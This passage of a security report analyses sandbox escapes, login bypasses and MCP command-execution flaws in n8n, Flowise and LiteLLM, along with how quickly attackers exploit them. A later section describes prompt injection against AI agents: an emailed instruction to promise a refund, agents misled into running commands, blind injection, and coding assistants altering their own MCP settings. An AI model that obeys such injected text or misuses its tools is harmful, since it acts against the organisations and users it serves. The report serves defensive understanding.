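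The developers kept discovering gaps in the restrictions one construct at a time. On 25 February, three weeks after CVE-2026-25049, they published CVE-2026-27577. OSV's copy of the advisory, *GHSA-vpcf-gvg4-6qwr* (2026), again reports "additional exploits" following CVE-2025-68613.

More bypasses followed in the second half of 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-65591 Detail* describes one in the filter's handling of computed property names, which the researcher had already exploited to get past the first repair. In August, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-72765* (2026) described an escape through arrow functions, a short way of writing a function. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-85165* (2026) lists four more positions in JavaScript's grammar where the filter resolved names wrongly. That flaw let a user alter objects in the server process until the next restart. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-85169* traces another escape to one of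 n8n's own additions to the language, the $fromAI function, which lets a model fill in a field.

Two flaws published in September instead let expressions change objects that the filter depended on. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-86076* explains that n8n had stored the filter's checking function where an expression could replace it with one that approved everything. In the editor, the same trick ran code in the browser session of anyone who opened the flow. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86083* (2026) describes an expression that tampered with a standard JavaScript function. n8n later used that function to generate code, and the attacker's code could end up in the result. Even a complete list of forbidden names would not have helped much against either flaw.

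These flaws bring the expression filter's total to at least ten CVE numbers in under nine months. Researchers' attention explains some of them, as it did for Langflow, because several teams were looking for flaws in n8n at once. But almost every new bypass used a construct that the previous fix hadn't covered, as one would expect from an incomplete blocklist.

n8n's developers have since moved away from relying on the filter alone. A newer engine runs expressions in an isolated environment, and n8n has made it the server's default from versions 2.35.0 and 1.123.73. SecureLayer7 recommends switching to it as a temporary workaround for CVE-2026-86076. The editor still uses the old engine by default, so the switch on the server does nothing for the half of that flaw that affects browsers.

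Researchers have escaped the new engine too. GitLab's *GHSA-hx4h-vr3m-45vh* (2026) describes a July flaw that let an expression corrupt objects in the main n8n process. The reported result was denial of service, meaning an attacker could make n8n stop working. That is much less serious than running commands, but it's only one case, and someone may yet find a worse use for a similar flaw.

### The same boundary in Python and in individual nodes

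Users who need more than an expression can write JavaScript or Python in the Code node. CVE-2025-68668, or "N8scape", is a flaw in the Python part. *N8Scape (Pyodide sandbox escape)* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) reports a severity of 9.9 and states that an attacker must be logged in to exploit it.

n8n ran this code with Pyodide, a version of the Python interpreter that works inside a JavaScript program. The developers blocked certain Python modules, including ones that start other programs. Those modules are mostly convenient wrappers around lower-level functions, though, and the functions themselves were still there. According to Tokarev and Pearl (2026), in *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes*, a user's code could call them through another standard library, get out of Pyodide into the surrounding JavaScript, and run commands with n8n's own permissions.

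Tokarev and Pearl found the same gap in six other products, including the spreadsheet Grist and smolagents, Hugging Face's library for building AI agents. They chose the products themselves, so the results don't give a failure rate for Python sandboxes in general, but they do make carelessness at n8n a poor explanation. Python programs can inspect their own objects and sometimes recover a blocked module that way. The available objects depend on the Python version and on what the application has already loaded, so an upgrade can allow a bypass that didn't work when the developers wrote their blocklist.

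Fixing one escape does not necessarily secure a sandbox. Tokarev and Pearl reported two ways out of the sandbox in Terrarium, an archived project from the AI company Cohere. Cohere released a new version that fixed one but left the other open.

n8n later moved Python code to a separate program called a task runner. AhnLab lists CVE-2026-0863 as an escape from the runner's sandbox. NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* describes another flaw in the Python Code node, where n8n hadn't sufficiently restricted some built-in Python objects. In Vulners' *CVE-2026-42234*, the attacker again escaped the Python sandbox, but the code then ran in the task runner's container, a separate environment from the main n8n process. Lahav (2026), in *Breaking AI Orchestration, Part 2*, reports an escape from n8n Cloud's Python sandbox as well, along with a way for strangers to take over other people's live chat sessions.

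CVE-2025-68697 was a smaller problem with JavaScript in the Code node. In an older mode, users could call n8n's internal helper functions to read and write files on the server.

Each node needs its own restrictions because it processes its settings with its own code. n8n's notice about CVE-2026-27577 also listed CVE-2026-27497, which allows remote code execution through the Merge node, a block that combines data from different branches of a flow. CVE-2026-33660 and CVE-2026-33696 are later flaws in individual nodes. Repairing the expression filter does not fix these flaws, so n8n's developers have to defend the boundary between a flow and its server in many places.

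### Ni8mare: from a web form to an administrator's session

In *Ni8mare*, Attias (2026) reports finding CVE-2026-21858 in the Form node, which puts a web form at the start of a flow, for example to let job applicants upload their CVs. The flaw is unrelated to code filtering, and attackers can exploit it without logging in.

When a visitor uploads a file, n8n normally saves it under a random name in a temporary folder and records the location. The flow then copies the file from there. But the form's code didn't check that a request was a file upload, so a sender could use another type of request and supply their own record, with a location they had chosen. n8n would then copy a file already on the server and pass it to the flow as though the visitor had uploaded it.

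The attacker still has to retrieve the file contents. Attias demonstrated this with a company knowledge base, where employees upload documents through a form and ask a chatbot about them. Attias used the form to load n8n's database and then its configuration file into the knowledge base, and got their contents from the chatbot. The database held the administrator's user ID, email address and hashed password (a scrambled form of the password). The configuration file held the key n8n uses to sign logins. Together, these details let an attacker forge an administrator's session, much as a stolen signing key did in Langflow's CVE-2026-33497.

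Attias did not need a second flaw to run commands, because n8n has a node that runs them and an administrator can add it to a flow. On a server where every editor may use that node, bypassing the expression filter gains an attacker very little.

Another researcher, Valentin Lobstein, published an exploit on the same day that used a different last step. It combined Ni8mare with CVE-2025-68613, a flaw in how n8n handles expressions, according to Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026). Ni8mare alone only lets an attacker read files, and the expression flaw requires an account. In the combined exploit, a forged session gives the attacker access to an account, and an expression then runs commands. N8scape could replace the expression flaw on some versions, and so could CVE-2026-21877, which lets a logged-in user run code by writing files.

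n8n versions from 1.65.0 up to, but not including, 1.120.4 had both flaws. Version 1.120.4 fixed only the expression flaw. Version 1.121.0 fixed Ni8mare but still had the expression flaw.

The developers released the fix, version 1.121.0, on 18 November 2025, nine days after Attias reported the problem. They published the advisory seven weeks later, on 7 January 2026. Administrators who update routinely were safe from Ni8mare before the advisory appeared, but until then the others had no public warning that the release was urgent.

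### How severe was Ni8mare?

Ni8mare has a CVSS score of 10. Attias described a full takeover and estimated that the flaw affected 100,000 servers. A day later, King (2026) argued in *The Ni8mare Test* that most organizations were not at immediate risk. King's employer, Horizon3.ai, had examined its customers' systems and found none that an attacker could exploit, even among those running vulnerable versions.

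King's argument holds only if the server has a form that strangers can open without logging in and the attacker has a way to see the copied file. A default installation meets neither condition. King found about 70,000 n8n servers with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, but only 76 that showed the chat component.

The search that produced the figure of 76 was too narrow to count all vulnerable servers. A chatbot is just one way to get a file back, and a search like this can miss a chat page at an unusual address. King thinks that any n8n form can be vulnerable, whereas Rapid7 limits the problem to forms that accept uploads. Horizon3.ai's customers pay for security testing and may well have safer configurations than other n8n users.

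Attias's figure of 100,000, by contrast, probably includes many servers that had no public form or were already running a fixed version, because it is close to the total number of n8n servers that anyone has found on the internet. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys counted 113,926 in July 2026. The advisory text in GitLab's *CVE-2026-21858* (2026) is closer to King's view. It refers to "certain form-based workflows" and states that further compromise depends on the configuration.

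heise's *Critical vulnerability in automation tool* replied that King might be right about Ni8mare alone, but that this was deceptive once an attacker added CVE-2025-68613. The German news site pointed to the public exploit as proof. This is a good reason to worry about servers that meet King's conditions, but it doesn't make such servers any more common. The exploit needs a forged session, and the attacker can forge one only after getting the files out. King's second condition therefore still applies.

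Armis' *Ni8mare in Automation* (2026) notes that many companies run n8n only on internal networks, where Ni8mare would mainly help an intruder who had already broken in some other way. Armis gives no count of these companies, and internal servers don't appear in internet scans, so nobody in this dispute can say how common this setup is.

A CVSS score can't settle the matter because it describes one flaw on a server where that flaw is exploitable. It doesn't record how many servers meet the conditions for an attack or which other flaws they have. CVSS 4.0, which n8n now uses for its main scores, has a field for whether an attack depends on special conditions at the target, but the field has only two values. A condition that holds on 76 servers therefore gets the same value as one that holds on 70,000.

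The scores for CVE-2025-68613 also vary. Rapid7 gives NVD's score of 8.8 ("high"), while LevelBlue gives 9.9 ("critical"). The two scores are based on different assumptions about whether the damage stays within n8n. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-68613* (2025) shows that GitHub assumed the damage would spread to other systems, while CVELogic shows an assessment based on the opposite assumption. GitHub's assumption seems more realistic for a server full of passwords to other systems. An administrator who sorted flaws by NVD's scores would have put this one below both Ni8mare and N8scape.

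### Logins and confirmed attacks

| Flaw | Cause | Login needed? | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68613 | Expression reached the real server process | Yes | 1.120.4, 1.121.1 |
| CVE-2025-68668 (N8scape) | Python blocklist missed lower-level functions | Yes | 2.0.0 |
| CVE-2026-21858 (Ni8mare) | Form accepted a false record of an upload | No | 1.121.0 |
| CVE-2026-21877 | User could write files that led to code execution | Yes | 1.121.3 |
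| CVE-2026-25049 | Several bypasses of the repaired expression filter | Yes | 1.123.17, 2.4.5, 2.5.2 |
| CVE-2026-27494 | Python sandbox left some built-in objects open | Yes | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-42234 | Python code escaped into the task runner's container | Yes | 1.123.32, 2.17.4, 2.18.1 |
| CVE-2026-65591 | Filter mishandled computed property names | Yes | 1.123.64, 2.29.8, 2.30.1 |
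| CVE-2026-72765 | Filter mishandled arrow functions | Yes | 2.31.5, 2.32.1 |
| CVE-2026-72772 | Embedded login trusted unverified email addresses | No, but the attacker needs a token that the server accepts | 2.31.5, 2.32.1 |
| CVE-2026-85169 | $fromAI exposed an internal object | Yes | 1.123.73, 2.35.4, 2.36.2 |
| CVE-2026-86076 | Expression could replace the filter's check | Yes | 1.123.76, 2.37.7, 2.38.2 |

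Version 2.38.2 or later has the fixes for every flaw in the table.

Of these flaws, CVE-2025-68613, which NVD scored at 8.8, has the clearest evidence of attacks, even though exploiting it requires a login. CISA added it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog on 11 March 2026, according to GCVE. NVD's record links to a February report by the internet company Akamai about Zerobot, malware that targets n8n.

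There is less evidence about attacks using CVE-2026-25049. CISA recorded no known exploitation on 5 February and judged that attackers couldn't readily automate an attack, but that was one day after publication.

According to *Exploited vulnerability* (Torres, 2026), VulnCheck added CVE-2026-72772 to its own catalog in early December 2026. CISA had not listed it at that point. The flaw is in a feature that lets another website log its users in to n8n with a signed token. n8n matched the token to an account by email address without checking that the other website had verified the address, so someone with a suitable token could log in as any user. The flaw affects only servers where an administrator has turned on the feature and set up at least one trusted key. VulnCheck cites public reports of attacks, but Torres has not confirmed them.

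Releases 2.31.5 and 2.32.1 fixed both this flaw and the escape through arrow functions. On an older server with the feature turned on, an attacker could have gained an account and then run commands from it, the same combination that Ni8mare and CVE-2025-68613 provided.

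## How can the tools given to an AI agent be turned against its server?

Attackers who broke into Langflow or n8n usually had to get code past a check, but the tools that companies give to AI agents can offer an easier way in. Many platforms connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In one kind of MCP connection, the platform starts a program that a user has named in the settings, so whoever controls those settings chooses what runs on the server. If an agent already has a tool for running commands, an outsider may be able to run them by sending the agent a well-chosen message, without access to the settings.

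### How an MCP connection starts a program

Suppose the shop keeps its delivery notes as files on the server and wants its email agent to read them. The agent needs an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents and is often small and runs on the same machine. The employee finds a ready-made one that reads files from a single folder and adds it to the agent's settings.

Obsidian Security's *1-Click RCE in Flowise (CVE-2026-40933)* describes MCP's two standard kinds of connection. With Streamable HTTP, the platform connects over the network to an MCP server that is already running. With stdio (short for "standard input and output"), the platform starts the MCP server as a new program on its own machine by running a command from the settings. The settings also contain the command's options and any environment variables it needs. Once the server starts, the platform requests a list of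 its tools. When the agent requests a delivery note, the platform sends the request to the server's input and reads the file's contents from its output.

Developers like stdio because many tools need local files, code repositories or a browser, and a local program needs no open network port or login of its own. On a programmer's laptop, stdio adds little risk because the programmer could start the same program by hand. But an employee who edits flows on a company server may not be allowed to run programs there. Because the platform starts the program with the platform's own permissions, anyone who can fill in the settings can indirectly run programs on the server.

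The command doesn't have to start a real MCP server, either. The platform can only find out whether a program supports MCP by starting it and waiting for a response, and by then the program has already run.

### Flowise ran the settings themselves as code

Flowise's developers added a Custom MCP tool in March 2025. It let anyone who could edit a flow enter their own MCP settings, and Flowise started the program named in those settings without sandboxing it.

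CVE-2025-59528 affected an earlier step, in which Flowise read the settings. Users type these settings as JSON, a common text format for data, and a Flowise function converted their input into valid JSON. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025), that function passed the input to a JavaScript feature that runs text as code. An attacker could therefore enter JavaScript as settings and have Flowise run it with full access to the server, even if no MCP server ever started. Version 3.0.6 fixed the flaw.

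SonicWall's *FlowiseAI Custom MCP Node Remote Code Execution (CVE-2025-59528)* credits Kim SooHyun with reporting the flaw. The same researcher later reported one of the flaws in Langflow's code checker. Corgea's *Flowise vulnerable to RCE via Dynamic function constructor injection* describes what looks like the same mistake in Flowise under another number, CVE-2025-55346.

Sources disagree about whether an attacker needs credentials to exploit CVE-2025-59528. SonicWall says unauthenticated attackers can exploit it, and OSV's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025) gives it the maximum score of 10, which assumes an attacker with no privileges. But Flowise says in its own advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-3gcm-f6qx-ff7p* (2025), that "only an API token is required", which means the attacker does need a credential.

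Flowise's version history probably explains the disagreement. SonicWall lists the affected versions as 2.2.7-patch.1 up to, but not including, 3.0.6. Flowise introduced accounts partway through that range, so an attacker needed no token on a default installation before version 3.0.1 but would normally have needed one on versions 3.0.1 through 3.0.5. SonicWall also reports real attacks on the flaw but doesn't say which of these versions the attackers hit.

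The missing login also made the Custom MCP tool dangerous even when it worked as its developers intended. Averlon's *CVE-2025-8943* describes a flaw, rated 9.8 for severity, that amounts to little more than strangers being able to use a tool that runs operating system commands. Flowise's advisory in GitLab's *GHSA-6933-jpx5-q87q* (2025) describes the same problem and adds that Flowise had no roles to separate trusted users from others. Requiring a login therefore kept strangers out but still let every user run programs on the server.

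### Importing a flow was enough

Flowise's developers next tried to limit which programs a user could start. They added a check, on by default, that allowed only a few commands and blocked dangerous file paths, special characters and changes to certain environment variables.

The permitted commands included Node.js, Python and Docker, because most MCP servers need one of them. All three run other programs. Obsidian Security showed that a user could have a permitted command download and run a package that an attacker had published. This required no unusual syntax, since people start legitimate MCP servers the same way. OX Security, another security company, reported a similar way around the check. Both reports became CVE-2026-40933, which OSV's *CVE-2026-40933* (2026) scores at 9.9 and lists as fixed in version 3.1.0.

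OSV describes the attacker as authenticated, but Obsidian found that an attacker doesn't need a login if they can get a legitimate user to import a file. Flowise users can export and share their flows, and an exported flow includes its MCP settings.

The danger comes from a menu in the Custom MCP node that lists the tools its MCP server offers. As soon as the editor draws the node, it requests this list from the Flowise server, which has to start the named program to get it. If the shop's employee downloaded a parcel-tracking flow from a forum and imported it, the program named in the file would run on the shop's server before the flow had finished appearing on the screen. The employee wouldn't have to save or run the flow, and Flowise wouldn't show an approval prompt.

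Exploiting Langflow's CVE-2025-34291, which Obsidian also found, likewise required a logged-in user to open a malicious web page. In both cases the request comes from a genuine user, so a login requirement doesn't stop it. Administrators who see "authenticated" in such a flaw's record may wrongly conclude that only a dishonest colleague could exploit it.

### More checks and more bypasses

After these reports, Flowise's developers blocked options that make the permitted commands run arbitrary code, which also broke some legitimate uses. Obsidian had recommended isolating the programs or turning stdio off by default, but the developers replied that they wanted to "limit what we know is bad" without removing a feature people might depend on. That aim is understandable, but it committed them to the same kind of blocklist that n8n's developers kept having to extend.

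CVE-2026-56274 followed within weeks. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-56274* (2026), the new check missed some dangerous options, including one that it blocked only in its abbreviated form. A separate check on access to local files also had a gap. An attacker needed either a Flowise account with any role or an API key with permission to view and update flows. Version 3.1.2 fixed the flaw. GitLab's *GHSA-m99r-2hxc-cp3q* (2026), a May advisory that points to the same release, mentions three bypasses that attackers could combine and probably describes the same problem.

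CVE-2026-73601, published in August, affects every version of Flowise before 3.1.3. OSV's *CVE-2026-73601* (2026) explains that a logged-in user could still run commands by setting environment variables that the check didn't cover, or by exploiting the folder where Flowise started the program. OSV adds that the flaw exists only when the administrator has set Flowise to use stdio, but Obsidian found that self-hosted copies of version 3.1.2 were vulnerable by default.

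In that test, Obsidian got past the checks with an environment variable that had the same effect as a blocked option. It decided not to report this bypass to Flowise, because adding another check would leave the underlying problem in place and lead to an endless series of fixes. It did publish a working exploit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Flowise Flaw Gives Attackers Full Server Control*. The two further CVEs in 2026 support Obsidian's argument about blocklists. But administrators were left with a public exploit against the newest release and no fixed version to install.

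They could still protect themselves by changing one setting to restrict Custom MCP to network connections, which stops Flowise from starting programs for it. Flowise Cloud, the company's hosting service, already had stdio turned off and was not vulnerable. It is unclear whether version 3.1.3 also stops Obsidian's method. The record for CVE-2026-73601 also concerns environment variables, but it names different ones, for a different permitted command.

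### LiteLLM's connection test

LiteLLM, the AI gateway, can also connect agents to MCP servers. It had a test function so that administrators could try a connection before saving it. The function accepted a complete set of MCP settings and tried to connect, which for a stdio server meant starting whatever program the settings specified. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) explains that the test required a valid LiteLLM key but didn't check the user's role.

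On versions 1.74.2 through 1.83.6, any virtual key the shop issued to its teams would therefore have let its holder run commands on the gateway, which holds the real provider keys. The email flow has a virtual key too, so an attacker who broke into the workflow server could have used it to attack the gateway. The shop had set up the gateway partly to prevent this. The official container images also run LiteLLM as root, the account with full control of the system it runs in, according to runZero's *Latest LiteLLM vulnerabilities*.

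Wiz used decoys to record attacks on this flaw. The attackers submitted settings for a fake MCP server, which downloaded a cryptocurrency miner and then responded to LiteLLM as a real MCP server would, so LiteLLM would have reported a successful connection. Wiz points out that any product that tests MCP settings by starting the program specified in them has the same weakness if an attacker can reach the test.

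CISA added CVE-2026-42271 to its catalog of exploited flaws on 8 June 2026 and gave federal agencies two weeks to deal with it (CIRCL, *CVE-2026-42271 (GCVE-0-2026-42271)*, 2026). In November, decoys run by the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that monitors attacks, were still recording attempts to exploit it (GCVE, 2026).

### How the login requirement disappeared

By the time CISA listed the flaw, attackers no longer needed a key on some servers. LiteLLM is built on Starlette, a Python library for web applications. A web request contains a path, which identifies the page or function the sender wants, and a Host header, which names the website. Starlette rebuilt the full address from the two without checking that the Host header was well formed. The missing check is known as CVE-2026-48710, or "BadHost".

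LiteLLM used the reconstructed address to decide whether a request needed a login. A sender could use a malformed Host header to make that address appear to lead to a different function from the one they were calling. LiteLLM would then apply the login rule for the apparent function but run the one the sender had called. Horizon3.ai's researchers confirmed on 1 June that this worked for the connection test, according to *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710*. A stranger could then run commands on the gateway, and the researchers rated the combination at 10.

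LiteLLM's developers say in their advisory, in GitLab's *CVE-2026-49468* (2026), that most installations are not affected, because companies often put another server in front of LiteLLM that checks or replaces the Host header. This is consistent with Horizon3.ai's finding that the attack works against a gateway that receives requests directly. Neither Horizon3.ai nor the developers counted how many gateways lack such protection, and the developers' advisory also carries a score of 10.

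Starlette 1.0.1 checks the Host header and ignores a malformed one, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-48710*. LiteLLM 1.83.7 fixes the connection test, but LiteLLM's developers list every version before 1.84.0 as vulnerable to the login bypass, so 1.84.0 is the safer minimum.

Wiz says other researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine the two flaws, but it doesn't describe the evidence. CISA's 8 June entry lists the flaw's use in ransomware campaigns as unknown, though the link may have emerged after that date.

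### A made-up token, and an administrator's rights

CVE-2026-59822 also let strangers into LiteLLM, but it gave them access to the tools that administrators had already connected. Some MCP servers use their own login system, and LiteLLM can pass a user's token on to them. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), when LiteLLM failed to recognize a token as one of its own keys, it could continue with an empty user record instead of refusing the request. That record carried no restrictions, so an attacker could get in with any made-up token.

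If the shop had connected its order database to LiteLLM as an MCP tool, a stranger could have looked up customers' addresses without running any commands on the gateway. Monitoring that looks only for unexpected programs would miss this. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), the flaw can be exploited without a login, has a severity of 8.8, and is fixed in version 1.84.0.

Wiz, whose researchers discovered the flaw, also saw attackers try it on its decoys with single-character tokens. The request Wiz published was for a list of available models. This is good evidence that attackers were looking for vulnerable gateways, but not that they took data from anyone's connected tools.

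LiteLLM's developers fixed CVE-2026-42271 by limiting access to the connection test, but administrators can still register stdio programs for the gateway to start. The Hacker News (2026) calls this a design trade-off and reports that Obsidian could use it to run commands on version 1.88.0. The fix therefore protects the server only if ordinary users cannot become administrators. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three flaws, CVE-2026-47101, CVE-2026-47102 and CVE-2026-40217, that together let an ordinary user become an administrator and then run code.

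An attacker wouldn't need those flaws on a server that accepts LiteLLM's default master key. Wiz scanned 3,074 public LiteLLM servers in February 2026 and found that 294 (9.6%) accepted the key, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*. The master key grants administrator rights, so anyone who knew the default could have used a documented feature to start a program on those servers. runZero also lists CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in the API key check that lets someone without a login interfere with LiteLLM's database queries.

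An attacker who controls a gateway can also gain control of other machines. Coding agents such as Claude Code run commands on a developer's computer when the model's output calls for them. If that output passes through LiteLLM, whoever controls LiteLLM can add commands to it. In Obsidian's demonstration, a developer typed only "hello", and the attacker gained control of the developer's computer.

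| Flaw | Cause | Login needed? | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flowise** | | | |
| CVE-2025-8943 | Custom MCP ran commands for anyone who could use Flowise | Not by default before 3.0.1 | Unclear; accounts since 3.0.1 |
| CVE-2025-59528 | Flowise ran the settings text as JavaScript | Disputed; probably only from 3.0.1 on | 3.0.6 |
| CVE-2026-40933 | Permitted commands could run an attacker's code | Yes, or a logged-in user must import a file | 3.1.0, but Obsidian bypassed the checks in 3.1.2 |
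| CVE-2026-56274 | Checks missed some options and file paths | Yes, any role | 3.1.2 |
| CVE-2026-73601 | Checks missed some environment variables | Yes | 3.1.3 |
| **LiteLLM** | | | |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Connection test started the named program | Any valid key; none in combination with CVE-2026-48710 | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-48710, CVE-2026-49468 | Malformed Host header misled the login check | No | Starlette 1.0.1, LiteLLM 1.84.0 |
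| CVE-2026-59822 | LiteLLM accepted an invented token | No | 1.84.0 |

### Is stdio itself the flaw?

According to SecurityWeek, OX Security believes MCP has a systemic command injection vulnerability "by design", which spreads to the products that use it. Anthropic, which created MCP, declined to change the protocol because it considers the behavior expected. Several makers of affected products gave OX a similar answer, according to Obsidian.

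Obsidian considers a product vulnerable if someone less trusted than the machine can influence the program it starts, and no permission check, sandbox or explicit approval stands in the way. By this rule, stdio isn't a vulnerability in itself. A programmer who starts an MCP server on their own laptop is just running software, but a Flowise server that starts programs for every user is vulnerable.

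Some products, such as GPT Researcher and Agent Zero, are harder to classify. Both are web applications designed for one person on one machine, often without a login. Both have CVE numbers for starting stdio programs, but the maintainers treated this as normal behavior for a local tool. That position is defensible until somebody puts the application on a public server, as people often do with tools of this kind.

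Obsidian's rule fits the cases better, because Flowise Cloud avoided the problem without any change to MCP. But OX has a point about scale, because if MCP leaves protection to each product, every development team has to recognize the danger for itself. Flowise's and LiteLLM's developers missed it at first, and Langflow's list of dangerous settings for MCP tools had gaps.

### When a message is enough

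A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one body of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this. For example, a customer could email the shop a sentence telling the model to promise a refund. In the original email flow, the damage would be small because the model only drafts a reply and a person checks it.

Now suppose the shop replaces the flow with an agent that decides which tools to use, and that one tool runs commands on the server, perhaps to convert attachments. An attacker could send a message telling the agent to use that tool for something else. The attacker needs no account, because the shop wants strangers to write to it. The agent is allowed to call the tool, so the attack doesn't rely on a vulnerability in the platform and there is no patch to install. But the attack works only if the model follows the instruction,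 and it may do so on one attempt and refuse on the next.

An attacker who sends such a message often can't see whether it worked, because the agent may answer without mentioning any command. Attackers have long had this problem with ordinary web flaws, and they solve it by making the server contact them. The command looks up an internet address the attacker created for that one target, and the lookup appears in the attacker's records. Wiz calls the version aimed at agents "blind prompt injection".

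Wiz reports such attacks on decoys running LangChain (a library for building agents), OpenWebUI (a chat interface for language models), Flowise, and Node-RED. When the attacks succeeded, the intruders then installed cryptocurrency miners.

However, Wiz didn't capture any of the prompts. It inferred them from the programs it saw the servers start and from published examples of prompt injection. Wiz says the prompt printed in its article is a reconstruction. The records are strong evidence that attackers ran commands on the servers, but much weaker evidence that they did it by persuading a language model.

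Other explanations would leave similar traces. Attackers also use lookups of this kind to test for ordinary command injection. A Flowise server attacked through Custom MCP would also start an unexpected program. The Node-RED case is the most doubtful, because anyone who can edit flows on an unprotected Node-RED server can make it run commands without a language model, and intruders were already installing miners on such servers. Wiz may have ruled these explanations out, but its article doesn't describe how it set up the agents or how many attempts succeeded.

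A decoy that records every message its agent receives and every tool call that follows could show how attackers turn the agent's tools against its server. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes a network of decoy agents that the company set up to learn which parts of AI systems real attackers try first and which techniques they use.

Prompt injection can also make a coding assistant edit its own MCP settings file. In the attacks OX Security described, the assistant then starts whatever program the new settings specify. According to Obsidian, the tools OX considered vulnerable include Windsurf, Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and VS Code. Only Windsurf's makers acknowledged and fixed the flaw, because the attack on Windsurf needed no action from the user. The other assistants ask the user to approve the change first. This is a real barrier, but it relies on a busy programmer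 noticing that a small edit to a settings file lets an attacker run a program.

### An intruder who wanted the agent's help

An attacker may also want an agent for its ability to analyze information. In October 2026, Jérémy Scion and colleagues at the security company Sekoia described an attack on a decoy Flowise server they had set up to study how attackers treat such platforms. One intruder stole the server's credentials, then tried to use its AI agent to help attack others. The intruder gave the agent material from real reconnaissance, the collection of information about targets.

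This use of an agent does not require a command tool or a hidden instruction. The intruder typed requests as any user might, so restricting the agent's tools would not have prevented it. One intruder on one decoy is little evidence of how common the behavior is. On a real company's server, the owner would have paid for the model's answers, and the model provider's records would have linked the requests to the owner's account.

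## How quickly and how widely are these flaws exploited?

Attackers tried to exploit CVE-2026-33017, the flaw in Langflow's public flows, within 20 hours of its disclosure in March 2026, according to a headline from The Hacker News that fixed-intel reproduces. By contrast, nobody reported an attack on Flowise's CVE-2025-59528 until more than six months after its fix. Attackers still use CVE-2025-3248, the flaw in Langflow's code checker that the developers first patched in early 2025. Most of these dates come from decoy servers and show when researchers first noticed an attack, so attacks may have started earlier.

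### From disclosure to the first attack

The table gives four dates for each flaw, where known. "By" before a date means that someone had reported attacks by then, usually because VulnCheck had added the flaw to its own catalog.

| Flaw | Fix released | Disclosure | First observed attack | Entry in CISA's catalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 (Langflow) | 31 March 2025 | 7 April 2025 | By 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 |
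| CVE-2025-59528 (Flowise) | September 2025 | About September 2025 | 6 April 2026 | Unclear |
| CVE-2025-68613 (n8n) | By December 2025 | December 2025 | By February 2026 | 11 March 2026 |
| CVE-2025-34291 (Langflow) | Unclear | Unclear | By 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0770 (Langflow) | Disputed | Unclear | By 14 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33017 (Langflow) | 14 April 2026 | March 2026 | Within 20 hours of disclosure | 25 March 2026 |
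| CVE-2026-5027 (Langflow) | Mid-April 2026 | 27 March 2026 | 20 May 2026 | None by 30 October 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 (Langflow) | About July 2026 | By 4 August 2026 | By 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33497 (Langflow) | Before March 2026 | 20 March 2026 | By 11 August 2026 | None by 30 October 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0768 (Langflow) | Unclear | January 2026 | 29 or 30 August 2026 | None by 30 October 2026 |
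| CVE-2026-58115 (Node-RED on Siemens devices) | Some fixes still pending in November 2026 | 11 August 2026 | 30 October 2026 | None by early November 2026 |

Administrators could not patch CVE-2026-33017 in time. Attacks began almost four weeks before Langflow 1.9.0 came out, and version 1.8.2, which looked like a fix, was still vulnerable. After the public exploit failed against a nightly build, a test version made from the newest code, Engelberg and Ouzan advised users to switch to one. Taking the server off the internet would also have worked.

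Flowise's administrators had much longer, about half a year, to install version 3.0.6 or later, which protected them from CVE-2025-59528. VulnCheck's decoys recorded the first attack on the flaw on 6 April 2026, according to longform.social. Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* reports that all the activity came from a single Starlink address at first.

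Attackers began exploiting CVE-2025-3248 within days of its disclosure and have kept using it. An intruder broke into one of VulnCheck's decoys through it in April 2026, more than a year after the first fix. In September, GreyNoise, a company that records internet scanning, reported 3,968 attempts on the flaw in one week and 4,770 on CVE-2026-0770, in a post reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025). GreyNoise found them in "ordinary commodity crawling", the automated traffic that reaches practically any public server. Trying an old exploit takes almost no effort once it is built into a crawling program, so we can't infer from these attempts how many old Langflow servers are left.

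Ready-made tools may explain some of the differences in timing. CrowdSec, which collects reports of attacks from machines in its network, saw little interest in CVE-2026-33497 for months, even though the advisory of 20 March included a working exploit. On 13 July, the makers of a popular open-source scanner added a test for the flaw. CrowdSec released a detection rule on 3 August and recorded the first matching request on 19 August. But VulnCheck had listed the flaw as exploited on 11 August, so the request CrowdSec recorded was probably not the first attack.

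Attackers don't always wait for a public exploit, however. VulnCheck knew of none for CVE-2026-0768 when its decoys began recording attacks in late August, seven months after the flaw was disclosed, according to Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks*. Administrators can't safely assume that a flaw will stay unused because it has gone a few months without known attacks or has no public exploit.

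### When did Langflow fix CVE-2026-5027?

A Langflow maintainer confirmed to Tenable, the security company that discovered the file-upload flaw CVE-2026-5027, that version 1.9.0, released in mid-April, fixed it. Bansal reported in June 2026 that the flaw had no patch. The Stack wrote that Langflow's maintainers had taken six months to acknowledge it and release a fix. The Hacker News (2026) later added the maintainer's confirmation to its own article.

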